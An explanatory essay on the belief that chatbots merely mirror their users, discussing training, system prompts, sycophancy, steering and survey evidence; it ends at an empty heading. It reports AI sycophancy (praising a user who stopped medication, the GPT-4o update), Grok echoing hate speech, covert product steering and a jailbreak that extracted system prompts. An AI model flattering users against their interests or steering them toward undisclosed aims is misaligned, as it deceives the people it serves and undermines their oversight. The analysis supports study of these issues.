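# The belief that chatbots are mirrors, and what it means for users' oversight of them

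## Folk theories, calibrated trust and where a chatbot's answers come from

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are programs that reply in ordinary language to whatever a person types. Each runs on a large language model, a statistical model of text that developers train on very large collections of writing. Some users hold the mirror belief, which is that a chatbot's answers only reflect what the user put in and add no aim of their own. This belief matters for safety because the user is often the only person who sees a given answer, and so the only one who can notice that something is wrong with it.

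When an AI system's output is flawed, users may blame their own prompt. One participant in *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025), an interview study, said of a chatbot that "for my mom, a president, it just wrote Miss Xyz". Participants in that study generally thought that bias showed more when a prompt was vague. A user who believes this might simply add the missing title to her request and think no more about the error. Users of image generators can be blunter. "It's all about the prompt... not AI," said one of the 17 participants in *How Creatives Approach GenAI Image Generation* (2026), after a picture fell short of what they wanted.

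The daughter may be right about her wording, since a fuller request would probably have produced the title. But her wording does not explain why the chatbot used "Miss" when given a vague request about a woman. That default came from something other than the user. The mirror belief could plausibly both help and hinder people in noticing such outside influences. Someone who expects a chatbot to echo her will probably be quick to discount its agreement, but slow to suspect it of pushing an opinion or a product that she never mentioned.

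### Folk theories and mental models

A folk theory is an informal explanation that a non-expert uses to make sense of how a system works. Experts have them too if "folk" describes the style of explanation, as it does in *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026). Much of the earlier research concerned social media feeds. DeVito, Gergle and Birnholtz (2017) studied Twitter users who had protested, under the hashtag #RIPTwitter, against a plan to let an algorithm order their feeds. A user who believed that the new feed would bury small accounts, for example, held a folk theory. Even if it was wrong, she could use it to predict what the feed would do and decide whether to be angry.

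According to Lin, folk theories of language models typically start from a real feature of the system and treat it as an account of the whole. The mirror belief fits that description. A user of Microsoft's Copilot quoted in *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026) said, "I would think it depends a lot on the way I asked the question," which is correct. The mirror belief may go wrong in assuming that the answer depends only on how the question is asked.

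A mental model is the picture of a system that a person uses to predict what it will do. The term overlaps with "folk theory", and the two differ mostly in how researchers use them. Popowski et al. (2026) explain in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* that researchers who collect folk theories care more about what users perceive than about whether they are right, whereas those who measure mental models check how well a user's picture predicts the system's behaviour. In *From Use to Oversight*, Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026) further distinguish functional mental models, which cover how to use a system, from structural ones, which also cover how it works. A user can have a good functional model ("if I give more detail, I get more detail back") but a poor structural one.

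The same person may also think of a chatbot in different ways at different times. In *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is*, Viana, Erickson and colleagues (2026) interviewed 36 graduate students, and 20 of them switched between treating the chatbot as a tool and treating it as something like a person. One of the 20 called it "just a mathematical framework" but, in the same interview, referred to it as "he" and described thanking it. Someone who says in an interview that chatbots are mirrors may therefore not act on that belief in every conversation with one.

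### What shapes an answer

Several things shape a reply before the user's message does, starting with pretraining. The developer feeds the model a huge body of text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and at each point the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, to lower a penalty called cross-entropy. For a single token the penalty is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that followed. The penalty is about 0.69 for a probability of 0.5 and about 4.6 for a probability of 0.01. Over billions of tokens, this moves the model's probabilities towards the patterns in its sources, including lopsided ones. If the texts tend to put "Miss" before women's names and the title of an office before men's, the model will give those pairings higher probabilities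 too.

Developers then train the model on curated pairs of instructions and responses, and ask people which of its outputs they prefer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a reward signal derived from those preferences adjusts the weights again. The ratings alter the same weights that hold the model's knowledge, and the model was not neutral beforehand, because its training text already carried the norms and omissions of the people who wrote it. Lin therefore lists the common belief that this stage adds a removable filter to a neutral core among his six misconceptions.

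After training, the weights stay fixed during ordinary use, but the company that offers the chatbot can influence its answers in other ways. One is the system prompt, a set of instructions from the developer or operator that the chatbot reads before the user's message and that users usually do not see. It can set a tone, rule out a topic or name a product to recommend. Some products also have filters that block or overwrite replies. According to Lin, the developers of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, aligned it under state-mandated constraints, and separate filters in the official app also interrupt or replace answers on subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen protests. Because DeepSeek published the weights, outsiders could tell how much of this behaviour came from the weights and how much from the filters, which they cannot do for closed models.

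Stored memory also shapes a chatbot's answers. The product keeps logs or a profile outside the model and inserts selected pieces into the text the model reads. When the chatbot recalls a user's job or politics, it is using that text, and its weights have not changed from talking to her.

When the user sends a message, the product combines it with the system prompt, the earlier conversation and anything retrieved from memory. The model then computes a probability for each possible first token of the reply. A sampling rule picks one token, which is added to the text, and the process repeats until the reply is complete. The rule usually involves some chance, so the same question can get different answers.

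The user writes one ingredient of a chatbot's answer and provides some of the material for another. Her words can change the answer a great deal, because all the text the model reads affects the probabilities of what it writes next. But her words don't account for the model's weights or for a system prompt she never saw, and the answer doesn't show which ingredient was responsible for what.

### Sycophancy, steering and hidden objectives

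Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) includes an example adapted from a real incident. A user writes that they have stopped taking their medication and feel they are on a spiritual path. The sycophantic reply begins "I am so proud of you". The researchers also wrote a neutral reply for comparison, which acknowledges the feeling and urges the user to speak to a healthcare provider.

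One explanation is training on human ratings, which can teach a model to produce what people approve of even when it isn't true. The resulting behaviour may also be much subtler than praise. In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) reviewed 70 papers and found that 44 dealt with the most obvious case, in which a model contradicts a correct answer to match a user's error. Far fewer looked at selective evidence, omissions or softened criticism. Of the 106 experts they surveyed, 94.3% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current systems, but the experts disagreed considerably about which behaviours count as sycophancy.

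Unlike sycophancy, which follows the user's view, steering moves a user's opinions or choices in a direction the user did not set. In another scenario from Shi and colleagues, a chatbot gives a politically slanted answer about an election and distorts the deadlines. One participant thought the answer seemed designed to "make me feel bad about one political party".

A hidden developer objective is an aim that the developer or operator built into a chatbot without telling its users. It can explain why a chatbot steers users, but the same reply can occur without it. Suppose someone asks which colour of light helps with falling asleep. The chatbot correctly recommends red and amber, then lists two named lamps with their prices. If the operator earns an undisclosed commission on those lamps, a hidden objective lies behind the list. If the model picked up the habit from shopping sites in its training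 text, the reply still steers the user, but nobody planned it. Shi and colleagues, who also used this scenario, count both cases as "brand favoritism" because they define manipulation by its effect on users, regardless of intent.

Sycophancy and steering can also look alike in a single answer. One way to separate them is to change who appears to be asking. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) did this with six models, all of which answered more like Democrats than Republicans on standard test questions. This lean shrank sharply, and in several cases reversed, when the prompt presented the asker as conservative, but it barely changed when the asker was presented as progressive. A fixed political leaning would have stayed roughly the same, so much of what earlier audits recorded as the models' own slant was probably accommodation to the kind of person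 who seemed to be running the test. Ordinary users don't see this comparison because they only ask as themselves.

A company could tune its chatbot to flatter people because flattered people stay longer. The answer would then look to the user like a plain reflection of herself, and the company's objective would be hidden. One of Shi and colleagues' participants suspected this of the reply about medication, describing it as "echoing your view so you stay engaged".

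### Trust in competence and trust in motive

Calibrated trust is trust that matches how reliable a system is, and whose interests it serves, in the case at hand. Suppose a chatbot is right in 70 of 100 answers and a user accepts 95 of them. She trusts it too much, because at least 25 of the answers she accepts are wrong and she has caught at most 5 of the 30 errors. Accepting fewer answers would not be enough. If she accepted 70 at random, her acceptance rate would match the chatbot's accuracy, but she could still expect about 21 of those 70 to be wrong and about 21 of the 30 she rejected to be right. To calibrate her trust, she has to tell the good answers from the bad ones, at least roughly, which is why the definition includes "in the case at hand".

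People are not especially good at calibrating their trust in a model. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), researchers oversold or undersold models of differing ability to the people who would work with them. The quality of the finished work depended on the model's ability, and the sales talk made no detectable difference. But the participants' evaluations reflected what they had been led to expect more than how the model performed.

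The definition covers motive as well as accuracy. If the chatbot that recommended the two lamps was right about amber light and both prices, a user who checked every fact would find no errors but still not know why those lamps were on the list. Trust in competence is the expectation that a system gets things right, while trust in motive is the expectation that it serves the user's interests and does not serve anyone else's at the user's expense. Like a human adviser, a system can warrant either kind of trust without the other (an excellent broker may be working on commission).

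The mirror belief is mainly about motive. Someone who thinks a chatbot adds no aim of its own sees no motive to worry about, but may still expect plenty of mistakes. An engineer in *Banal Deception Human-AI Ecosystems* (2024), a survey and interview study of misleading answers from ChatGPT, said, "It hasn't lied to me. I take it as incompetence." That view gives a user reason to check facts. A participant in *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* (2025), who was shown a chatbot committing a misdeed such as coaxing someone into a rigged game, concluded that "It's looking out for its best interests", which "would come from whoever programmed it". A user who thinks this has reason to ask who gains. The mirror belief also affects judgments of competence, because a user who blames her own prompt for every poor answer will overrate the system's ability. Checking answers can correct that mistake, but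 not a mistake about motive.

### User oversight and detection

User oversight is the part ordinary users play in finding and reporting faults in a chatbot's behaviour. Rismani and colleagues, drawing on the European Union's AI Act, describe human oversight as the ability to notice, question and intervene when a system's output may be inappropriate or harmful. Detection, a user's recognition that an answer was slanted, is the noticing step. Users cannot question an answer or intervene without it, but oversight can still fail in many ways after detection.

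People may recognise that an answer is slanted and still prefer it. Shi and colleagues showed 34 participants 11 pairs of replies, one manipulative and one neutral, and reported that participants recognised the manipulation in 310 of 374 cases. (Their average of about 7.5 recognised patterns per participant implies a lower total, nearer 255.) In 57 of the 310 cases, the participant preferred the manipulative reply. This share varied with the kind of manipulation. Of the 27 people who recognised the ideological steering, 7 preferred it, compared with 1 of the 31 who recognised the product placement.

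People may also notice a fault and let it through. Rismani and colleagues asked 48 people to write a cover letter within a time limit, using an AI assistant that sometimes suggested text with deliberate spelling and grammar errors. All the participants noticed errors in the suggestions, but some accepted faulty suggestions anyway. Those who had watched a longer video explaining how the assistant worked, as well as how to use it, accepted more of them relative to the length of their letters. This comparison is weak evidence because it was exploratory and the results of an eight-person pilot had pointed the other way. Still, spelling mistakes are about the easiest faults to see and fix, unlike slanted recommendations.

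Users cannot see some faults during a conversation. *MonitrLLM* (2026), a project that collects users' conversations, ratings and notes on the outcome, includes a conversation that looked productive and that the user rated positively. Only the outcome note showed that it had failed.

Oversight also depends on what the user blames for an error. The daughter with the invitation did notice that "Miss" was wrong, but she blamed her own request, so she fixed the draft and had no reason to report anything. The developer learns nothing from such a correction, and the next person who asks vaguely about a woman in high office is likely to get the same result.

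## What it means to call a chatbot a mirror, and how far it is true

People who call a chatbot a mirror may mean that it reflects its user, that it reflects humanity, or that it is passive and has no aim of its own. The mirror belief is that a chatbot reflects its user and is passive in this sense. It doesn't include the claim about humanity, though the two are easy to confuse because they share a metaphor.

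### Reflecting the user, reflecting humanity and having no aim

The neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski (2022) made an early case that chatbots reflect their users. He discussed three interviews with language models that had led to very different conclusions about the models' intelligence. He suggested that what looks like intelligence in a model "may in fact be a mirror that reflects the intelligence of the interviewer". If he is right, readers of such interviews may learn more about the interviewer than about the model.

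One of Sejnowski's examples appears in a 2023 Salk Institute press release, *AI chatbot ChatGPT mirrors its users to appear intelligent*. He asked GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT, for the world record for walking across the English Channel, and it answered 18 hours and 33 minutes. According to the release, it would have replied "nonsense" if he had first told it to answer nonsensical questions that way. The answer reflected him to some extent, because the idea that people walk across the Channel came from his question, but the time came from the model.

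The philosopher Shannon Vallor uses the metaphor differently in her book *The AI Mirror*. In a 2024 interview with New Humanist, she compared a model's algorithm to the surface of a mirror, and the human writing it learns from to the light. The model's output is then an image of that writing, whoever is asking. One of her examples draws on a well-known puzzle about ferrying a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river without leaving the wrong two together. When researchers asked models of the time simply how to take a goat across a river in a boat, the models suggested many pointless trips back and forth. Their answers reflected the puzzle rather than the easier question they had been asked.

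Vallor does not think the image is faithful. The review *Shannon Vallor's The AI Mirror* quotes her warning that mirrors also "magnify, occlude, and distort" what they show. She also said in the interview that an AI mirror can reflect only the past. That is too strong if it means that these systems never produce anything new. Lin, for example, describes AlphaEvolve, which combines a language model with evolutionary search. On 67 mathematical problems, it matched the best known solutions in most cases and improved on several.

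People may call a chatbot passive because they think it has no mind and so cannot want anything. Even if they are right, its answers could still serve somebody's aim. A vending machine wants nothing, but its owner decides which snacks go at eye level. Vallor denies that AI systems are minds and warns that human institutions can use them to take power from people. Some products aren't passive even in the everyday sense. Lin points out that when a model's output triggers actions, such as database queries, and the results go into its next prompt, the whole loop can work as a decision-making controller.

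Each of the three claims can be true when the other two are false. A scripted telesales program might repeat callers' words back to them because callers who feel heard buy more. It reflects the user, but not humanity, since it has learned nothing from human writing, and it isn't passive, since it serves the seller. A language model whose operator has told it to recommend the same bank to everyone reflects humanity in its phrasing and its knowledge of banking, but its recommendation doesn't reflect the user and isn't passive. A toy that answers questions by rolling a die is passive, since it has no aim, but it reflects neither the user nor humanity. Evidence for one claim is therefore not evidence for the others, and someone who reads that AI "reflects us" shouldn't conclude that it reflects them personally.

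### A test for mirrors

Suppose we write a chatbot's answer *y* as a draw from the probability distribution

*p*(*y* | *s*, *h*, *x*; *w*)

where *s* is the system prompt, *h* is the history (the earlier conversation and anything the product retrieves from memory), *x* is the user's message and *w* stands for the model's weights. If the chatbot were a pure mirror, this distribution would stay the same when only *s* or *w* changed:

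*p*(*y* | *s*, *h*, *x*; *w*) = *p*(*y* | *s*′, *h*, *x*; *w*′)

for any other system prompt *s*′ and any other weights *w*′. The test compares distributions because single answers differ by chance anyway. Passing it would not be enough to make something a mirror, since a program that replied "yes" to everything would pass too. A mirror's answers would also have to change with *h* or *x*. The history has to stay fixed during the test because it includes the chatbot's earlier replies, which *s* and *w* have already influenced.

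Suppose a thousand people send a chatbot the same message, "Which phone should I buy for under £400?", with no earlier conversation. Phones from brands A and B suit the request equally well, and the chatbot recommends each brand to about 500 people. The operator then adds a line to the system prompt in favour of brand A. Another thousand people send the same message, and the chatbot recommends brand A to about 800 of them. The message, history and weights haven't changed, so the users' wording can't explain any of the rise from 50% to 80%, and the chatbot fails the test.

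None of these people could tell this from the answer they got. About 500 of the 800 would probably have got brand A under the old system prompt too, but all 800 see the same recommendation. Suppose one of them had thought there was a 10% chance that the operator was favouring brand A. The answer she got should raise that to only about 15%, which is (0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.5), because she had an even chance of getting brand A without any favouritism.

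Real models fail the test when the weights change. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, asked 12 models to think of things to do with a plastic bottle. They worded the request in ten ways and collected 100 answers for each combination of model and wording. The choice of model accounted for about 41% of the variation in how original the ideas were, and the wording for about 36%. For the number of ideas, the model accounted for about 51% and the wording for only about 4%. With pure mirrors, the model's share would have been zero both times. The exact percentages depend on which models and wordings the researchers picked, and their wordings did not address the number of ideas. (A user who asked for exactly five would probably get five.)

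The differences between models can be political too. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures, with plain requests such as "Tell me about Edward Snowden". They then had each model rate how favourable its own descriptions were. The ratings varied with the region where the model was built and with the language of the request, which the user chooses. The comparison closest to the test is among American models answering in English, which also differed significantly on matters related to progressive values. Because each model rated its own descriptions, some of the differences could come from the rating step rather than from what a user would read.

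A user can't easily run this test herself. She can change her message and, to some extent, the history, but the system prompt and the weights normally stay the same. Almost all the variation she sees therefore comes from her own input or from chance, and she may confuse the two. In the phone example, two identical requests under the original system prompt would produce different brands half the time. If she adds "please" to the second request and the brand changes, she might think her wording caused it. Haase and colleagues warn researchers about the same mistake. In their study, chance differences between one model's answers to the same wording accounted for about 11% of the total variation in originality and 34% of the variation in the number of ideas, so a single answer to each prompt is a poor guide to the prompt's effect.

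### What is true in the belief

People who call chatbots mirrors are right that a user's input matters a great deal. For *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026) studied a million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. They had Claude estimate how many years of education a reader would need to understand the user's prompts and the chatbot's replies. Across 117 countries, the national averages for prompts and replies had a correlation of 0.925, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship.

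This fits Sejnowski's suggestion, at least for the level of the language. But averages for whole countries can match much more closely than individual conversations, and the topic probably explains part of the match. For software help, both the prompts and the replies took 13.8 years of education to understand, while for managing everyday life the prompts took 9.1 years and the replies 9.4. Appel and colleagues point out that a system prompt could make a model use simple language with everyone. Claude adapts to its users in this way partly because of how Anthropic trained and instructed it.

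*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly how a user's history changes the answers she gets. For two weeks, 38 students at American colleges used a chatbot that ran on GPT 4.1 Mini, averaging 90 queries each. The researchers then asked several models new questions with and without these histories, and compared the answers, so in terms of the test, *x* stayed the same and *h* changed.

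The researchers adapted ten of the new questions from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. In all ten cases, the forum's users had decided that they were. The researchers counted an answer as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done something wrong. Another model judged the answers, and it agreed with the majority of three human raters 81.5% of the time. In a separate comparison, the researchers replaced the conversations with a "memory profile" for all five models. This was a summary of the student extracted from the conversations, with an instruction to personalise the answer.

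| Model | Sycophantic answers with no history | Change with the student's conversations | Change with a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | no significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | no significant change | no significant change |

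The history clearly mattered for some models, but much of the extra agreement doesn't look like a reflection of the individual. The researchers also tried histories made of unrelated, machine-generated conversations that contained nothing about the student. These raised agreement by 15 points in Llama 4 Scout, 9 in Gemini 2.5 Pro and 5 in GPT 4.1 Mini. In the two models where the researchers checked, it made no significant difference how well the model had understood the student's personality. And the memory profiles, which produced the largest increases, came with an instruction that no student had written. Jain and colleagues suspect that such instructions may matter more than what the model knows about the user. (The Llama figures are the least reliable, because the researchers had to discard many histories that made the model produce gibberish.)

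The results for political viewpoints looked more like mirroring. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini each wrote short explanations of possible government policies on topics such as immigration and taxes, and the students rated how closely these matched their own politics on a four-point scale. Having a history made no significant difference by itself. But when the model could infer a student's politics very accurately from it, the explanations scored about a quarter to half a point higher than when the model could infer nothing. The weights mattered at least as much. Without any history, GPT 4.1 Mini's explanations averaged 3.22 and Claude's 2.64, a gap of more than half a point.

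Jain and colleagues studied a small group of students using one chatbot for two weeks, and had to build their own memory system because companies don't expose theirs for testing. Longer use might produce stronger mirroring, as they expect. Their results support the modest claim that what a user has told a chatbot can change its answers, sometimes towards her own views, but not the claim that a chatbot is only a mirror.

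### Mirroring as a developer's choice

A chatbot may also mirror its users because its developer instructed it to. In April 2025, many users complained that ChatGPT had become absurdly flattering after an update to GPT-4o, the model behind it. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) published a comparison of the system prompts from before and after OpenAI's first attempt at a fix. The earlier prompt included the line "Try to match the user's vibe, tone, and generally how they are speaking." The later one instead had an instruction to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". OpenAI had published neither prompt. *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up* (Goldman, 2025) reports that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator said he had tricked the model into revealing them.

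The line about matching the user probably did not cause the flattery. According to Willison, OpenAI later said that it hadn't, and other observers reported that the line had been there much longer. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), posted after the company withdrew the update, points to several changes in training, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

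The instruction still shows that a company can ask a chatbot to mirror its users. Someone who wrote to ChatGPT in slang and got slang back would have seen something very like a reflection of herself. If the system prompt had asked for formal English, the same message would probably have got a formal reply. The resemblance was real, but it depended on *s*, so a chatbot that mirrors people on instruction fails the test for being a mirror.

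A similar line seems to have done more damage at xAI, the company that makes the chatbot Grok. In July 2025, Grok's account on X posted an explanation of some offensive replies, which Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog. According to the explanation, three lines in Grok's instructions had led it to reinforce users' existing leanings, including hate speech in the same thread, to make its replies engaging. One of the lines told Grok to understand the tone, context and language of a post and "Reflect that in your response." xAI had identified the lines partly through ablations, which means removing pieces of a system to see what changes. This is the test from the phone example, carried out by people who could edit *s*. Users in those threads could not see the instruction, though they may have noticed Grok repeating their own opinions.

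### Two arguments about what believers notice

If answers depend on more than the user's input, a person who holds the mirror belief could miss the other influences. The argument for this has three premises:

1. A believer credits any slant she sees in an answer to her own wording.
2. Having explained the slant that way, she does not look for another cause.
3. Steering that nobody looks for mostly goes unnoticed.

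So believers will mostly fail to notice steering or any hidden developer objective behind it. In the phone example, a believer may well see that the answer leans towards brand A, but she assumes that something in her question, perhaps the price, caused this. She doesn't think of the operator's line in the system prompt.

The strict form of the belief leads almost directly to the premise that a user will attribute a slanted answer to her own wording. The premise is weaker for people who hold the belief loosely, since someone who thinks that answers depend "a lot" on the question can still suspect the company. The belief doesn't require her to then stop looking for other causes; whether she does is a matter of psychology. If her wording caused the slant, different wording should remove it, so a believer who rephrased her question ten times and kept getting brand A would have a reason to doubt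 the belief. But she has little reason to try this when she already has an explanation, and one or two attempts may seem to work by chance. When nobody is looking for steering, people will probably miss a slight lean toward one of two reasonable phones far more often than an advertisement in the middle of medical advice.

Even if all three premises are true, they don't show that the belief makes anything worse, because people without it might miss steering just as often. Let *a* be the chance that a user who looks for another cause notices the steering, and *b* the chance for a user who doesn't look. If a share *L* of a group looks, the group notices *La* + (1 − *L*)*b* of the cases. Assuming that *a* and *b* are the same for everyone, the gap between non-believers and believers is

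(*L*₁ − *L*₂)(*a* − *b*)

where *L*₁ is the share of non-believers who look and *L*₂ the share of believers. Suppose that 30% of non-believers and 10% of believers look, and that looking raises the chance of noticing from 5% to 40%. Non-believers would then notice 15.5% of cases and believers 8.5%, a gap of 7 percentage points. If looking raised the chance only to 8%, the gap would be 0.6 points. The belief does much harm only if it stops people from looking and if looking works.

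The belief that chatbots are mirrors could help users guard against sycophancy. A chatbot that mirrored its user would agree with her whether she was right or wrong, so a user who holds this belief should give its agreement no weight as evidence.

A user who believes a chatbot is a mirror would sometimes dismiss its agreement too readily, but trusting that agreement too much can be a larger mistake. Suppose a chatbot agrees with users 90% of the time when they are right and 70% of the time when they are wrong. A user who is 50% sure of something and hears the chatbot agree should become about 56% sure (0.9 / (0.9 + 0.7) = 0.5625). The believer stays at 50%, because she expects a mirror to agree with her whether or not she is right. A user who takes the chatbot for an independent adviser, and expects it to agree with 80% of correct opinions and only 20% of wrong ones, goes up to 80%. The believer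 is wrong about how the chatbot works, but her estimate is off by only about 6 percentage points, compared with about 24 for the other user.

This argument is about what a believer should do, but she might still enjoy the agreement and feel surer of herself. It also applies only to agreement. A pure mirror could not suggest a phone she had never heard of, so the belief gives her no way to weigh that suggestion, and she may mistake it for something she already had in mind.

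The two arguments are compatible because they concern different faults, but both faults can occur in one conversation. For example, a company may tune its chatbot to flatter people so that they stay longer. Someone who believes chatbots are mirrors would be right to discount the flattery, but would have no reason to ask why the company wanted it. If the chatbot praises her plan to replace her phone and then names brand A, she may ignore the praise and still buy that brand.

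## What surveys and interviews show about who holds the belief

The evidence on how many people hold the mirror belief is indirect. In the largest relevant study, about 4% of the Americans who gave a metaphor for AI compared it to a mirror or something similar, but most of the published examples of these comparisons are about AI reflecting humanity in general. When pollsters asked Americans in 2025 what AI does when it responds to a question, the most common reply was that it looks up the answer in a database.

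### Asking for a metaphor

The metaphors come from *From tools to thieves* (Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at Stanford University and the coaching company BetterUp. They recruited about a thousand people a month through Prolific, a website that pays people to join studies, in 12 of the 16 months from May 2023 to August 2024. Each participant completed the sentence "AI is like ... because ...". The researchers told participants that they cared more about how people were thinking than about accuracy.

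To keep out answers written by AI, the researchers disabled copying and pasting and discarded 276 answers that closely resembled ChatGPT's. After all exclusions, they had 11,790 metaphors. A language model turned each one into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. A clustering program then sorted about 80% of the metaphors into 50 clusters, which the researchers merged by hand into 20 groups. They added a leftover metaphor to a group if its embedding was close enough to the group's average, which left about 10% of the metaphors ungrouped.

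The largest groups compared AI to a tool, a brain or a search engine. The mirror group had 419 metaphors, or 3.6% of the total. With so many answers, the margin of sampling error for that figure is only about a third of a percentage point.

The make-up of the sample could matter more. The researchers describe it as nationally representative, but about two-thirds of the participants had at least a bachelor's degree, and people aged 65 or over made up less than 3% in most months. Mirror metaphors were significantly more common among people aged 18 to 37 than among older people, so the sample probably overstates how common these metaphors are among American adults. The gender and ethnic differences that Cheng and colleagues describe involve other metaphors, such as "genie" and "robot".

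Mirror metaphors also became less common during the study. The correlation between the month and their share was −0.70, which means the share fell fairly steadily but doesn't measure how far. (One table in the paper omits the minus sign, but the text lists mirrors among the metaphors in decline.) Comparisons with computers and search engines declined too, while more people compared AI to a teacher, a friend or an assistant. People generally expect a teacher to know things they don't, so if anything, this trend suggests that the mirror belief was becoming less common. The last metaphors date from August 2024, and opinions may have changed since.

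### A mirror of whom?

Cheng and colleagues describe the group as comparing AI to "a mirror that reflects, imitates, or mimics humans", where "humans" could mean the user or people in general. None of the seven examples they published clearly describes AI as reflecting the person using it. One participant wrote that AI reflects "the content of humanity". Another wrote that it reflects "the worst of our humanity and the people that create it", which is nearly the opposite of the mirror belief because it describes AI as reflecting its developers. A third chose the magic mirror from *Snow White*, which tells the queen something she doesn't want to hear.

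The closest example compares AI to an echo chamber because so much of its output comes from "what people have told it and what it has read". These people might include the user, but might equally be whoever wrote the training text.

Some participants in other groups came closer to the mirror belief and may hold a loose form of it. One of those who compared AI to a tool wrote that it works like a car engine, in that "the more you put into it the more you get out of it". Another wrote, "It depends on how you use it." A participant who compared AI to He-Man action figures, all made from the same few moulds, added, "I think input really matters with AI."

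The 4% could therefore overestimate or underestimate how common the mirror belief is. If only a quarter of the mirror group meant that AI reflects its user, and nobody in the other groups believed this, the figure would be about 0.9%. If the whole mirror group and half of the 1,233 people in the tool group believed it, the figure would be about 8.8%. The question was also about AI in general, so some participants may have been thinking of image generators or robots.

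### Trust and willingness to use AI

After giving their metaphor, participants rated three statements from 1 to 5: that AI would produce accurate output, that it would have a positive effect on most people, and that it would be safe and secure to use. The researchers combined the ratings into a trust score. They measured willingness to adopt AI with five questions on a seven-point scale, including questions about relying on its information and sharing feelings with it.

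They then used regression to estimate how each metaphor related to these scores among otherwise similar people. The table shows some of the results as differences from people whose metaphors were outside the groups in the regression, and "none" means no statistically significant difference.

| Metaphor | Share of answers | Change over time | Difference in trust | Difference in willingness to adopt AI |
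|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | 10% | no clear trend | none | none |
| Brain | 10% | no clear trend | +0.15 | +0.23 |
| Search engine | 9% | fell | −0.10 | −0.15 |
| Assistant | 8% | rose | none | none |
| Mirror | 4% | fell | −0.17 | none |
| Friend | 2% | rose | none | none |
| God | 1% | rose | +0.16 | +0.40 |
| Thief | 0.5% | no clear trend | −0.60 | −0.69 |

People who gave mirror metaphors scored 0.17 lower on trust in AI, which is a small difference if the score runs from 1 to 5 like the ratings behind it. All the metaphors together explained only another 3% of the variation in trust after the researchers accounted for demographics and use of AI. The estimated association between mirror metaphors and willingness to adopt AI was −0.07, which could easily be chance.

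The regression also adjusted for how warm, competent and human-like each metaphor made AI seem, so the figure for mirrors leaves out any difference in trust that comes from those impressions. If someone trusts AI less because she thinks of it as a mirror and mirrors seem cold to her, that difference would count towards warmth instead.

These figures are correlations, and Cheng and colleagues say their data can't show what causes what. Thinking of AI as a mirror might make people trust it less. But people who already distrust AI might also be more likely to call it "a distorted mirror", and writing the metaphor first might have influenced participants' ratings.

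The trust score also combines trust in competence with trust in motive. Suppose one user expects a chatbot to make mistakes but not to have bad intentions, and rates the statements 2, 4 and 4. Another expects accurate answers but has doubts about the chatbot's effects and safety, and rates them 4, 3 and 3. Both users' ratings add up to 10, but only the first user's fit the mirror belief. A lower score also doesn't mean better calibrated trust, because the researchers did not compare anyone's trust with how reliable a system was.

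### Databases, scripts and smarter machines

In August 2025, the Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research surveyed 2,301 American adults, with a margin of error of 3.2 percentage points. They published the full data, which the education researcher Punya Mishra analysed in his blog post *How do people think AI works?* (2026). One question was about what AI does when it responds to a prompt:

| Answer | Share of adults |
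|---|---|
| It looks up the exact answer in a database | 45% |
| It guesses what words should come next, based on patterns it learned | 28% |
| It follows a script of prewritten responses | 21% |
| A person in the background writes the answer | 6% |

Regular users did no better. Among them, 44% chose the database and 27% the correct answer about guessing words.

None of the four answers describes a chatbot as reflecting its user, so people who hold the mirror belief would have had to choose something else, and the survey can't show how many of them there are. But the database answer conflicts with the strict form of the belief. If a chatbot's reply is already stored in a database, the user's words may select it but don't supply its content. Someone who chose that answer could still blame her own wording for a bad result, as people do with search engines.

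The database theory could also weaken the argument that believers are worse than other people at noticing steering. A database may seem as free of motives as a mirror, so people who think of chatbots as databases may be no more likely than believers to look for steering. If many non-believers think this way, the mirror belief may make little difference. The 21% who think a chatbot follows a script have a better reason to be suspicious, because somebody must have written the script.

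Mishra worries that people who believe chatbots retrieve answers from a database will trust them too much, since they think they are getting verified facts. This is plausible, but Cheng and colleagues found that people who compared AI to a search engine trusted it slightly less than the comparison group. That finding doesn't strictly test Mishra's worry, because a person can compare AI to a search engine without believing that its answers are already stored somewhere.

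Many people also treat chatbots as sources of things they don't already know. In a survey by the Imagining the Digital Future Center (2025), 68% of the 239 American users who answered the question said they used language models to find facts quickly, like a search engine. *Close encounters of the AI kind* (Rainie, 2025), the report on the same survey, states that 49% of users said the models they used were smarter than they were. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a chatbot only reflects its user's intelligence. But 55% of the 261 users who answered a different set of questions said they used the models for brainstorming, and a chatbot that develops a user's own ideas could seem much more like a mirror.

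### The company behind the chatbot

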